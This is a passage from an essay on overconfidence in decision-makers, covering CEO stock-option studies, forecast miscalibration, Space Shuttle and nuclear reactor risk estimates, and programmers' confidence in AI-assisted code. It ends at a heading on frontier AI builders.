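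The researchers predicted that overconfident executives would invest more when their companies had spare cash. Suppose investors value a company at $900 million, and its chief executive needs $100 million for a project. If she raises the money by selling new shares, the buyers will own 10% of a company worth $1 billion. But if she thinks the company will be worth $1.5 billion, she will feel she is giving away $150 million to get $100 million. She may drop the project, then revive it when the company earns an extra $100 million.

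The data fit this prediction. Of 113 executives who had at least two chances to keep an option past the 67% mark, 58 met the Holder 67 definition. At their companies, each extra dollar of cash flow went with about 23 cents more investment than at the other companies, or 17 cents after Malmendier and Tate adjusted for differences between industries. Across the whole group, investment rose by about 21 cents per dollar before any adjustments. When they used the Longholder measure and divided companies into fifths by how much they depended on selling shares, the effect was significant only in the most dependent fifth, where it was about 50 cents.

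These results show that investment followed cash more closely, but they do not show that the extra projects were bad. In Malmendier and Tate's model, an executive who overrates her company's existing business more than its new projects will invest too little.

### What happened when they bought other companies

Takeovers provide a more direct test, because investors react as soon as a company announces one. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2007), Malmendier and Tate studied takeovers by 394 of these companies. They counted only deals worth at least 5% of the buyer's value, and tightened the Longholder definition by requiring the share price to be at least 40% above the option's fixed price when the option entered its last year.

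| | Longholders | Other executives |
|---|---|---|
| Years with at least one takeover | 108 of 662 (16%) | 343 of 3,249 (11%) |
| Average change in the buyer's share price, relative to the market, around the announcement | −0.90% | −0.12% |

Longholders had 65% higher odds of making a takeover in a given year than other executives, which means they were about 55% more likely to make one. The difference in investors' reactions grew from 0.78 to about 1.1 percentage points after the researchers accounted for how the buyer paid, whether the companies were in the same industry, and other factors.

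The evidence for other parts of the theory was weaker. Malmendier and Tate expected overconfidence to lead to more takeovers mainly at companies with plenty of cash, which can fund them without selling shares that the executive considers too cheap. Longholders had 97% higher odds of making a takeover at those companies and 55% higher odds elsewhere, but the difference between these two figures was not statistically significant. With the Holder 67 measure, the result for investors' reactions depended on how many days the researchers counted and whether they included failed bids.

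The investor Warren Buffett described the same belief in a 1981 letter that Malmendier and Tate quote. He compared managers who buy struggling companies to princesses who expect their kiss to turn a toad into a prince, and wrote, "We've observed many kisses but very few miracles." These managers overrate what they can do for the company they buy, which resembles an illusion of control. Keeping a stock option is less specific evidence of that illusion, because an executive might be overrating either her own influence or the demand for a product that would sell equally well under somebody else.

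### Other reasons to keep an option

An executive might keep an option because she knows something good about the company that investors don't. If so, she should earn more by waiting. In the investment study, Malmendier and Tate compared the returns on 182 sets of options that executives had kept past the 67% mark with what the executives would have earned by cashing them in during the fifth year and buying the S&P 500 index. They concluded that the executives did not beat the market, but their figures are less clear. Waiting earned an average of 3.6% a year more, although 46% of the sets did worse and the returns varied widely. That average would be statistically significant if the 182 results were independent, but they came from only 86 executives. In a similar comparison in the takeover study, the average difference was about −0.5%, effectively zero.

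A better test is to look only at executives who lost by waiting, since they presumably had no valuable inside information. Executives who had lost money by waiting on at least one option still invested about 24 cents more per dollar of cash flow than those who hadn't waited. In the takeover study, the Longholders who would mostly have done better by cashing in earlier made significantly more takeovers than other executives. Longholders who had gained by waiting did not make significantly more, but the two groups of Longholders didn't differ significantly. Inside information may therefore explain some of the pattern, but it can't explain all of it.

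A taste for risk alone wouldn't explain why investors disliked these executives' takeovers more, or why the executives tended to pay in cash instead of shares. The evidence about payment is thin, because the preference for cash was not significant among Longholders as a whole.

The evidence also counts against the explanation that executives kept their options to signal the company's good prospects to investors. Investors who believed the signal should have welcomed longholders' takeovers, but they reacted worse to them than to other executives' takeovers. Longholders also continued to make more takeovers than other executives after the options had expired, when they had nothing left to signal, although that result was only marginally significant. Longholders also don't look like people who knowingly waste shareholders' money to run a bigger company, because such people would want to move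 their own money out.

Malmendier and Tate concede that one could call such executives "simply 'stupid' or low-skilled". They answer that unskilled executives would make all kinds of mistakes, while the Longholders' mistakes consistently suggest that they expected too much of their companies. They also measured confidence without using options, by comparing how often newspapers and magazines called an executive "confident" or "optimistic" with how often they used words like "cautious" or "frugal", and their main results held. Journalists may be more inclined to call an executive confident when her company is doing well, but any tax or financial reasons she has for keeping an option are unlikely to affect how they describe her.

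Together, these tests make optimism the best single explanation, at least for large American companies in the 1980s and early 1990s, but they can't show that any particular executive who keeps her stock options is overconfident.

### Finance chiefs and the stock market

Executives can also be too sure of a forecast's accuracy even when the forecast isn't too optimistic, an error called overprecision. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from financial executives over ten years. Each forecast included a range that the executive thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual return, but only 36% of the ranges contained it.

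If the forecasts were centered correctly and returns followed a bell curve, the ranges needed to be about 2.7 times as wide. For example, an executive who gave a range of 0% to 12% should have given one of about −10% to 22%.

Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, studied 14,800 stock market forecasts by chief financial officers. The forecasts were neither too high nor too low on average, but the ranges executives gave for likely returns were far too narrow. They widened their ranges after the market landed outside an earlier one, but not enough to correct the error.

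Nobody at an ordinary company controls the S&P 500, so executives' forecasts of it can't reveal an illusion of control. However, Ben-David and colleagues found that executives who gave narrow ranges for the market also gave narrow ranges for their own companies' prospects. These executives may set aside too little money or time even if their central forecasts are sound.

Overprecision could even cause the option measure to miss an executive's optimism. An option is worth more when the share price might swing widely, because the owner gains from a large rise but can let the option expire after a fall. As Malmendier and Tate point out, an executive who underestimates those swings has less reason to keep her options. She might exercise them early and appear modest by their measure, even though she is far too sure of her forecasts.

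### More patents under confident executives

Overconfidence might still help a company whose executives would otherwise be too timid. In *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low (2012) studied American companies between 1993 and 2003. They identified confident executives by how late they exercised their stock options and by how the press described them. Companies with such executives spent more on research. These companies also obtained more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often, even after the researchers accounted for that spending. The advantage appeared only in innovative industries.

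The *Internet Appendix for "Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?"* (Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh, 2012) allows a rough estimate of how much companies with confident executives differ from other companies. The table converts some of the results into percentage differences. For this test, an industry counted as innovative if its patents received more citations per company than those in the median industry.

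| | Confident by options | Confident by press |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, innovative industries | +17% | +36% |
| Citations, innovative industries | +28% | +57% |
| Patents, other industries | −2% | −3% |
| Citations, other industries | −6% | −3% |

None of the differences in other industries was statistically significant. The researchers' main definition of an innovative industry, based on citations per patent, produced some odd classifications. Computer makers and business services, a category that includes software, qualified in all 11 years. Trucking and warehousing qualified in ten, while chemicals and pharmaceuticals qualified in only two. The results in the table are based on a different definition and are similar, so the odd classifications probably don't explain the pattern.

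Past success is a more serious problem for these measures, because an executive whose company's shares have soared is more likely to hold options with large gains and to be called confident by journalists. Malmendier and Tate added five years of past share returns to their analysis of takeovers, and their results changed little. When Hirshleifer and colleagues did the same for innovation, the results for the option measure weakened, especially in the sample of all industries, but confident executives in innovative industries still had more patents and citations. The researchers argue that this test is too strict, because the share price may already have risen in expectation of the executive's inventions.

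The link between executives' confidence and companies' inventiveness could also exist because inventive companies choose confident leaders. Hirshleifer and colleagues found similar results after leaving out executives who had recently joined, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. A board could have hired a confident executive ten years ago because the company was already inventive.

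Hirshleifer and colleagues suggest that confidence helps innovation because it offsets an executive's fear of failure, but does more harm in takeovers because executives overestimate how well they can control a larger organization. If this is right, a technology company might benefit from a confident chief executive when it does research but still need a skeptical board when she wants to buy a competitor.

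### What share prices leave out

Patents and share prices are weak evidence of whether an executive underestimates the danger of a product, especially when most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose a technology has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $50 billion. If the chief executive thinks the chance is 0.1%, she underestimates the expected loss to everyone else by $450 million a year, but the company's by only $9 million, which would hardly affect what she thinks its shares are worth.

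She could therefore cash in her options at the right time and buy other companies at sensible prices, yet still be badly wrong about the accident. A Longholder could also judge her company's safety correctly while overrating its future profits.

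## Whether optimism pays, and why optimists end up leading risky ventures

Companies with confident chief executives obtained more patents, but investors reacted worse to their takeovers, so overconfidence seems to have both benefits and drawbacks. Many risky ventures have an optimist in charge, which can happen even if optimism helps none of these leaders and the average person's judgment is unbiased.

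### Whether illusions help the people who have them

Taylor and Brown argued that an inflated view of oneself, the illusion of control and unrealistic optimism are normal and good for people. The idea of these three "positive illusions" grew out of Taylor's research with cancer patients, according to *Positive Illusions and Well Being Revisited* (1994), and within six years about 250 studies had used it.

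Colvin and Block (1994), in *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental-Health*, concluded that neither the reasoning nor the evidence supported the claim that positive illusions foster mental health. One difficulty is that a talented student who calls herself talented is probably happier than average but has no illusion. Another is that many studies ask the same people to rate both their abilities and their happiness, so anyone who answers every question favourably will look both deluded and contented. Shedler, Mayman and Manis (1993) used clinical interviews instead and found that people with overly positive views of themselves could look maladjusted. The two sides never agreed. In their rejoinder, *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited*, Block and Colvin (1994) wrote that the two interpretations could not be reconciled and urged readers to make up their own minds.

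Later evidence on well-being is more favorable to Taylor and Brown. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Dufner and colleagues found that people who overrate themselves tend to be better adjusted, even when other people, including clinicians, judge their adjustment. Overrating oneself also predicted better adjustment later. Benefits for achievement are harder to find. Robins and Beer reported in 2001 that college students who overrated themselves felt better in the short term but were no more likely to do well academically or to graduate, and their self-esteem declined over time.

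A small illusion could be worth having even if it changes no outcome, because people enjoy looking forward to success. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) point out in *Optimal Expectations* that a slight bias brings this pleasure and does very little harm, because a small error seldom changes a decision, and when it does, the options were nearly equally good. Suppose each percentage point by which a founder overrates her chances gives her one unit of happiness, while her worse decisions take away 0.1 units times the square of the error. If she overrates her chances by one point, she gains 1 unit and loses 0.1. At five points, the best she can do, she gains 5 and loses 2.5. At ten points the gain and the loss are equal, and beyond that she would be better off knowing the truth.

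According to *Positive Illusions* (2011), the illusion stays small mainly because feedback corrects people who go too far. This is plausible for students, who get grades every term, but much less so for an engineer whose system rarely fails, because decades may pass before a failure corrects her.

### When a wrong belief leads to a better choice

Illusions might also help people by making them bolder. In a model that Dominic Johnson and James Fowler published in 2011, two rivals each decide whether to claim something valuable. If only one claims it, she gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, which harms them both, and the stronger one wins. Neither can judge the other's strength exactly, and each claims the prize if she thinks she is stronger.

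Suppose that Ann is slightly weaker than her rival and would lose a fight, but the rival misjudges her and backs off 20% of the time. If the prize is worth $100 and a fight costs each of them $10, claiming it earns Ann an average of:

0.2 × $100 − 0.8 × $10 = $12

If Ann judged her strength correctly, she would leave the prize alone and get nothing, so overrating herself makes her richer. If a fight cost $50, she would lose an average of $20 by claiming the prize, and she would do better to judge her strength accurately or even underrate it. At these odds, overconfidence pays only if the prize is worth more than four times the cost of a fight.

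However, Ann doesn't need the false belief. In *Evolution*, a commentary on the model, Van Veelen and Nowak (2011) note that a rational person with an accurate view of herself could also choose to challenge rivals who look slightly stronger. The model therefore explains why boldness might survive, but not why it should come from a mistake. Ann also profits at her rival's expense, because the prize exists whoever takes it, and every extra fight wastes $20 between them.

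Gossner and Steiner (2016), in *Optimal Illusion of Control and Related Perception Biases*, found an advantage to the illusion of control that doesn't depend on beating anyone. They asked what a person should remember if her memory is bound to lose some information. She works out the probability that she has a lot of control and stores a number. Later she recalls it with a random error and uses it in many different decisions. An error hurts her only if it changes what she chooses. A moderate error rarely makes the wrong option look best when she has a lot of control, because her options then tend to differ widely in value, whereas with little control they tend to be closer in value and easier to confuse.

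For example, suppose she repeatedly chooses between two plans. The gap in value between them is typically three times as large if she has control as if she doesn't, and knowing which plan is better in one case doesn't help her predict which is better in the other. The true probability that she has control is 50%. If the gaps follow bell curves centred on zero, remembering the probability as 70% changes her choice about 6% of the time, while remembering it as 30% changes her choice about 11% of the time. The average loss from remembering 30% is about three and a half times the loss from remembering 70%. Since she can't avoid errors altogether, she does best to store a number slightly too high.

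*On the Cost of Misperception* (Gossner and Steiner, 2018) shows, in a more general version of the model, that the direction of the best bias depends on the decisions a person faces. An earlier model by Steiner and Stewart, in which the uncertain probability affected only one of the options, implied that people should overrate small probabilities, whereas the 2016 model implies that they should underrate them. In my example with the two plans, overrating her control could easily be the worse mistake if one plan could end in a disaster that only real control would prevent.

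### How unbiased judgments produce optimistic leaders

Without either model, we can still explain why the people running risky projects are optimistic about them. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) assumes only that people start with different beliefs and choose whatever they think is most likely to succeed. They are then more likely to choose an option whose chances they overrate than one whose chances they underrate.

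Suppose a founder can pursue one of three ideas, each with an actual 50% chance of success. She is equally likely to judge each idea's chance as 30%, 50% or 70%, so her judgments are right on average. But she picks the idea she rates highest, and the average rating of that idea is 63%. If she had ten ideas to choose from, it would be nearly 70%. A researcher who asked her only about the firm she started would find her much too optimistic, even though she has no general tendency toward optimism. Researchers also found founders in Finland and the United States much too optimistic.

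She could correct for this by lowering her estimate of the idea she rated highest, as a careful bidder would in an auction. Van den Steen's decision-makers don't, because each thinks her own starting beliefs are correct and that people who disagree are mistaken. Each therefore thinks her choice is at least as good as everyone else's. In *Skill or Luck?*, Van den Steen (2002) derives an exaggerated sense of control from the same mechanism, along with a tendency to credit success to skill and blame failure on bad luck. A founder who was sure her plan was good will naturally blame bad luck when it fails, so she learns less from the failure than an outsider who had doubted the plan.

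Companies can add to the effect when they choose leaders by results. Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor modelled this in 2008 as a contest between managers to replace a retiring chief executive. The board sees what each manager's project earned but not how much risk she thought she was taking.

In a hypothetical group of ten managers, three underestimate risk. The seven careful ones choose a project that is certain to earn $10 million. The other three each choose a gamble that earns $20 million a quarter of the time and $4 million otherwise, for an average of $8 million. If the board promotes whoever earns the most, it has a 58% chance of promoting a manager who underestimates risk, because that is the chance that at least one of the three gambles pays off (1 − 0.75³). If the winners of ten such contests later compete in the same way for a more senior job, the chance rises to 79%. Managers who underestimate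 risk are therefore more common in senior jobs than at the bottom of the company, where they make up 30%, even though nobody became more biased on the way up.

The board may be choosing sensibly, since good results are also evidence of ability. Goel and Thakor argue that some overconfidence makes a company more valuable if its chief executive would otherwise be too cautious, though too much destroys value. Li, in *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection*, found that overconfident chief executives were disproportionately common in innovative industries. Promotion contests could be the reason, but boards in those industries may simply prefer confident people.

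Van Veelen and Nowak describe the same effect in roulette. People who think they are good at roulette lose money on average, but the biggest winners will still be among them because they play the most. If only the top few performers in a field attract money and attention, most of its well-known people could be optimists even though optimism is a losing strategy.

### When a few optimists help the group

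A group might still gain from having some members who trust themselves too much. Bernardo and Welch (2001), in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, consider a group in which most people copy others. Copying is often sensible for an individual, but the group learns nothing from it.

Suppose people choose between two methods one after another, and each person has private evidence that points to the better method 60% of the time. If the first two people choose the same method, the third should copy them even if her own evidence points the other way, because she has one piece of evidence against their two. Everyone after her should copy them too, for the same reason. The copiers will be right 69% of the time, however many of them there are, because they all rely on the first two people's evidence.

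An overconfident person ignores the crowd and follows her own evidence. She is right only 60% of the time, so she would have done better to copy others. But other people can infer her evidence from her choice. If 21 people acted this way, someone who followed the majority of them would be right about 83% of the time.

In the model, overconfident people make more mistakes and so die more often. A group therefore does best with a limited number of them. Everyone copies an early mistake if there are too few, while a group with too many loses more members than their information is worth. The group benefits because each mistake mainly hurts the person who makes it, and the rest survive to learn from it.

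### One yes among ten

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied cases in which a mistake affects everybody. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two wild rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859 and reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Many other people could have brought rabbits over, but it took only one who thought it was a good idea. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

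The general problem arises when several people or groups can each start something that affects all of them, and none can stop the others. Suppose that any of ten groups could launch a project whose true value to the world is −1, meaning that it does more harm than good. Each group wants what is best for the world, so it goes ahead if it estimates that the project's value is positive. The groups' estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.

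A single group makes the wrong decision only if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. The other 84% of the time it correctly holds back. All ten hold back with a probability of 0.841^10, or about 18%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

1 − 0.841^10 ≈ 82%

The chance that at least one group launches the project is about 50% with four groups and 97% with twenty. More harmful projects are less likely to be launched. If the true value were −2, the chance with ten groups would be about 21%.

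Bostrom and colleagues stress that nobody in this model is selfish or biased. The ten estimates correctly average −1, but the highest averages about +0.5, and that one decides. The groups that go ahead overrate the project by about 1.5 on average. Anyone who studied only those groups would think the project's builders were strikingly optimistic. This is the same winner's curse that leads unbiased bidders to overpay for companies, except that here the whole world bears the loss.

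The 82% figure assumes that the groups' errors are independent. But groups read the same research and hire people with similar training, so their errors will be correlated. The table shows how correlation changes the chance that the harmful project goes ahead, and what happens if the groups instead share their estimates and act on the average.

| Errors | Each group decides alone | Groups act on their average estimate |
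|---|---|---|
| Independent | 82% | Less than 0.1% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 54% | 9% |
| Identical | 16% | 16% |

Correlated errors make it less likely that one group will be far more optimistic than the rest, but they also make sharing less useful, because it won't reveal a mistake that all ten groups have made.

Sharing may also be impossible, for instance if the information is itself dangerous. Each group could then require a higher estimate before going ahead. If they all required an estimate above +1 instead of above zero, the chance of launching the harmful project would fall from 82% to 21% with independent errors. A beneficial project with a true value of +1 would still go ahead 99.9% of the time, because only one group needs to launch it.

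Another remedy is for the groups to vote and respect the result. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least six of the ten would favor the harmful project is only about 0.2%. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that some groups may have decided long ago that the project was a bad idea and never acquired the means to carry it out. A vote among those who can launch it excludes these groups, which biases the result towards approval.

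The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted without general approval have mostly done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may support this view, and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of his colleagues with access presumably would not have. But they suggest that people may remember successes better than failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have made past societies too cautious, in which case a push towards action would have helped.

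The arithmetic partly supports the critics. If a project's true value is +1, a single decision-maker would wrongly reject it 16% of the time, while ten independent groups would almost never all reject it. Whether any group should be free to go ahead therefore depends on how many of the available projects are harmful, how harmful they are, and whether anyone can undo them.

### Who pays for the mistake

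Suppose a hundred optimistic owners each run a business with a 10% yearly chance of a serious accident. If an accident bankrupts the owner, about 35 of them will still be in business after ten years, and there will have been about 65 accidents. If other people bear the losses, all hundred owners will still be in business, and there will have been about a hundred accidents. Many owners may have been promoted or attracted new investors by then.

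Shifting losses onto other people also raises the level of optimism that is best for the founder. The founder who gained one unit of happiness for each point of optimism did best by overrating her chances by five points. If nine-tenths of the losses from her bad decisions fell on other people, she would do best by overrating her chances by 50 points. She would gain 50 units and lose 25, while everyone else would lose a total of 225. People don't choose their beliefs this deliberately, but she would have little reason to question a belief that benefited her.

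Making an overly optimistic developer legally liable for harm from an accident would help less than it seems. If she thinks an accident has a 0.1% chance when the true chance is 1%, she will think the penalty is ten times less likely than it is. Compulsory insurance could work better, because the premium would depend on the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of hers.

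## Engineers' estimates of failure in systems they build

A developer who thinks a 1% yearly risk of failure is 0.1% could go decades without discovering the mistake. An outsider can detect it only if the developer's estimate was recorded and the technology has been used enough for failures to occur. The Space Shuttle and nuclear reactors meet both conditions. Software fails far more often, but researchers have mostly asked its developers how confident they feel instead of asking for a probability of failure.

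### What NASA expected of the Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people aboard. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the investigating commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of such a disaster ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

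| | Chance of losing a shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|
| NASA management's estimate | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers' estimate | about 1 in 100 |
| Actual losses, 1981–2011 | 2 in 135 (1 in 68) |
| NASA's 2011 reassessment, first flight | 1 in 12 |
| NASA's 2011 reassessment, flights just before Challenger | about 1 in 10 |

Two space shuttles were lost in 135 flights. The chance of losing at least that many was about one in a million by management's estimate of the risk and 39% by the engineers' estimate. The engineers were therefore much more accurate than their managers, which counts against the simple claim that builders underestimate the danger of what they build.

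The engineers did not all agree, however. Feynman reports that, for the main engines alone, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. NASA's own engineers at the Marshall center said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. The company that built the engines was the most optimistic of the three, but NASA's management was even more optimistic, at 1 in 100,000. No main engine ever destroyed a shuttle, but 135 flights are too few to confirm Rocketdyne's estimate. Even if Marshall's figure was right, there was a 64% chance of completing them all without an engine failure.

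The last two rows of the table suggest that the engineers were too optimistic as well. In *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), NASA's safety staff used lessons from 30 years of flights to recalculate the risk at earlier dates. If they are right, the early flights were about ten times as dangerous as the engineers thought. The recalculated risk may be too high, since with a 1 in 10 risk of losing the shuttle on each flight, NASA would have had only about an 8% chance of completing the 24 flights before the Challenger disaster without a loss.

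### How much of the error was bias

A risk calculation can include only the failures that someone has thought of. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, estimated the effect of this limit by removing from NASA's model what the Challenger and Columbia accidents had revealed. The true risk just before Challenger was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found at the time. An unbiased analyst in 1986 might therefore have calculated a risk of about 1 in 50 when the true risk was 1 in 10.

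The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 is within a factor of two of what that analyst would have found, so overlooked failure modes could account for most of their error. Management's estimate is 2,000 times too low even when compared with the analyst's figure.

Feynman offered two explanations for management's figure. Managers may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success so that funding would continue, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. The second explanation is plausible because shuttle managers lacked the calculations most likely to correct them. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* reports that NASA had stopped calculating such risks during the Apollo moon program because the results were disturbingly high and might have alarmed the public. GAO's 1996 report *Space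 Shuttle* also recounts that managers had tried to resolve potentially serious problems themselves instead of telling their superiors.

The launch schedule gave people a reason to relax their standards. On several flights before the Challenger accident, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, although the design allowed for no erosion. In one case the erosion was a third as deep as the cut that had made a ring fail in a test, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman compared them to engineers who find a crack a third of the way through a bridge's beam and conclude that the bridge is three times as strong as it needs to be.

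Something similar happened with the engines' turbine blades. NASA's original rule let an engine run for only half as long as two test engines had run without failing. After cracks appeared in one set of blades at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made that the limit. Officials then argued that a crack didn't count as a failure unless the blade broke.

Each successful flight seemed to justify these decisions. But 24 flights in a row would succeed 79% of the time if the risk were 1 in 100, and almost always if it were 1 in 100,000, so the record did little to show whether the engineers' estimate or management's was right. The eroded seals were much better evidence. Hamlin found that the risk barely fell during the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The risk could also rise unnoticed. Benjamin and colleagues describe how NASA stopped using Freon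 to apply foam to the fuel tank, which caused more debris to hit the shuttle and raised the total risk by about 80%.

### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

Nuclear engineers had few accidents to learn from in the early 1970s, so they estimated the risk of one from the failure rates of a reactor's parts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first full analysis of this kind. Over three years, sixty people led by MIT professor Norman Rasmussen traced thousands of sequences of events that could melt a reactor's core, estimated how often pumps, valves and operators fail, and combined the results. They calculated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and thought their probabilities could be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction.

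Such calculations depend heavily on whether failures are independent. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, cites a 1966 General Electric analysis in which three safety systems each failed once in a hundred years. Multiplying the three probabilities gives one catastrophe in a million years. But if a flood or fire disables all three at once every thousand years, the true risk is about one in a thousand per year, and making each system more reliable will hardly reduce it. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami disabled 12 of 13 backup generators. If each had an independent 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing 12 in the same year would have been about 1 in 100 billion.

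A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis criticized Rasmussen's team for treating such common causes inadequately (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). The group called the study "a conscientious and honest effort" and could not tell whether its core-melt figure was too high or too low. Some assumptions made reactors look safer than they were, while others, such as giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident, made them look more dangerous. But the reviewers were certain that the team had understated the uncertainty. This error, called overprecision, can occur without optimism about the risk itself.

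The industry's defenders agreed that the study understated its uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* concluded that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12, but that its margins of error were too small by a factor of 13.

In January 1979 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Congress that it no longer endorsed the executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study and that it considered the study's estimate of the overall risk of reactor accidents unreliable (statement sent by chairman Joseph Hendrie, 1979). Ten weeks later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

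### Which accidents and which reactors to count

How the study's figure compares with the accident record depends on what one counts. The table uses figures from Benjamin and colleagues, Raju, and a later NRC guide.

| Accidents counted | Reactor-years | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima (as one accident) | about 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Eight commercial reactors with melted fuel, including three at Fukushima | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
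| Eleven reactors, including experimental ones | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Three Mile Island only (US water-cooled reactors) | about 3,840 | 1 in 3,840 |

In every row, cores melted more often than the study predicted. Rose and Sweeting (2016) likewise estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that almost all statistical studies have found that the industry's method greatly underestimates the risk.

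The NRC objects that these averages treat all reactors as identical. Chernobyl's design was very different from the American reactors that Rasmussen's team studied, and operators have made many improvements since the early accidents. The last row is therefore the fairest comparison, but it contains only one accident. Even if the study's figure was correct, there was about a 17% chance of at least one core melt in that many reactor-years, so the American record alone can't show that the study was wrong.

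Analysts also disagree about whether reactors have become safer with experience. Rose and Sweeting found little or no sign of learning from past accidents. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* notes that most core melts happened in the industry's early years, many of them at research reactors, and argues that the present risk is significantly lower than the historical average.

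Missing failure modes again explain much of the gap. Benjamin and colleagues note that poor control-room instruments turned a manageable fault at Three Mile Island into a core melt, a possibility the study had left out. Operators at Chernobyl made kinds of mistakes that no analysis then covered. Only Fukushima resulted from a known type of risk, and counting it alone gives one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000. Rasmussen's team may therefore have judged the dangers they knew about quite well. They were less justified in saying that they were unlikely to have missed any accident that would significantly change the result.

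Institutional pressure affected how the government presented the figure. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had begun the study to help Congress decide whether to extend a law on liability for nuclear accidents. According to Hendrie's statement, Lewis thought the executive summary was a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, rather than a real summary. This gives reason to distrust the summary, but it doesn't show that the engineers skewed their calculations.

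Companies that sell reactors have given much lower figures. Raju cites estimates of one core-damage accident per 1.4 million reactor-years for a design by the French company Areva and one per 2 million for a design by the American company Westinghouse. At the second rate, a fleet of about 450 reactors would have one such accident every 4,400 years. Raju argues that the accident record rules out such figures, even if safety has improved rapidly. However, that record comes from older reactors, for which the study had predicted a far higher rate. It is stronger evidence against trusting the method's very low estimates in general than against these particular designs.

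Raju also argues that the industry's desire for legal protection from liability shows it doesn't believe its own figures. If so, incentives lead companies to announce one number and act on another. But a company that believed its figures might still reasonably want protection from a one-in-a-million accident that would bankrupt it.

Some evidence also points to comparative optimism. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, a common response abroad after an accident is "we don't build our reactors that way". This can be correct, and largely was when Americans said it about Chernobyl. It becomes a bias when people use one real difference to dismiss every other lesson from the accident.

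### Confidence in secure software

Software engineers face a similar problem, because an insecure program can work perfectly until somebody attacks it. *I Am Fine but You Are Not* (Rhee, Ryu and Kim, 2005) found that computer users rated their own security risks below other people's, and that this optimism was related to how much control they thought they had over the threats. A later survey of managers, *Unrealistic optimism on information security management* (Rhee, Ryu and Kim, 2012), found that they rated their own organizations as safer than others.

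Most of the managers could have been right if a few badly defended organizations suffer most of the attacks. They also had a professional reason to give a reassuring answer, because a security manager who reports a high risk may seem to be criticizing her own work. To tell whether an answer was well-founded, diplomatic or an honest misjudgment, researchers would need to compare the ratings with later breaches or with the results of break-in attempts by hired experts.

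In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Participants who could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model, wrote less secure code than the others on most of the tasks, yet were more likely to believe that their code was secure. They had no product to sell or launch date to meet, so commercial pressure can't explain their confidence. It doesn't have to be wishful thinking either, because code that runs the first time looks like good code, and a person who doesn't know about a vulnerability has no reason to look for it.

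That assistant is now obsolete. In 2025 Veracode, a company that sells security testing, gave coding tasks to more than 100 newer models and found security flaws in 45% of the results. Models have improved a great deal since then. Veracode also tested only the code and did not ask programmers how much they trusted it.

A 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared programmers' beliefs with their results, although it measured speed rather than security. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, but it increased it by 19%. Afterwards they still believed AI had reduced their time by 20%. The slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools, but the developers misjudged even the direction of AI's effect on work they had just done.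 Security is harder to judge than speed, because a programmer may never hear about a flaw.

Researchers could test programmers' estimates directly by asking how likely each piece of their code is to contain a serious flaw, then having independent experts attack it. NASA's shuttle programmers worked under a similar arrangement. Feynman found that a separate group took an adversarial attitude and tested their software as a customer would. Everyone treated an error found at that stage as very serious, and only about six had been found up to then. Feynman did not see standards gradually slipping, as they had in the work on the boosters and engines. However, managers had recently suggested cutting back the expensive tests, which they considered unnecessary so late in the shuttle program.

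## Whether frontier AI builders underestimate the risks of their systems

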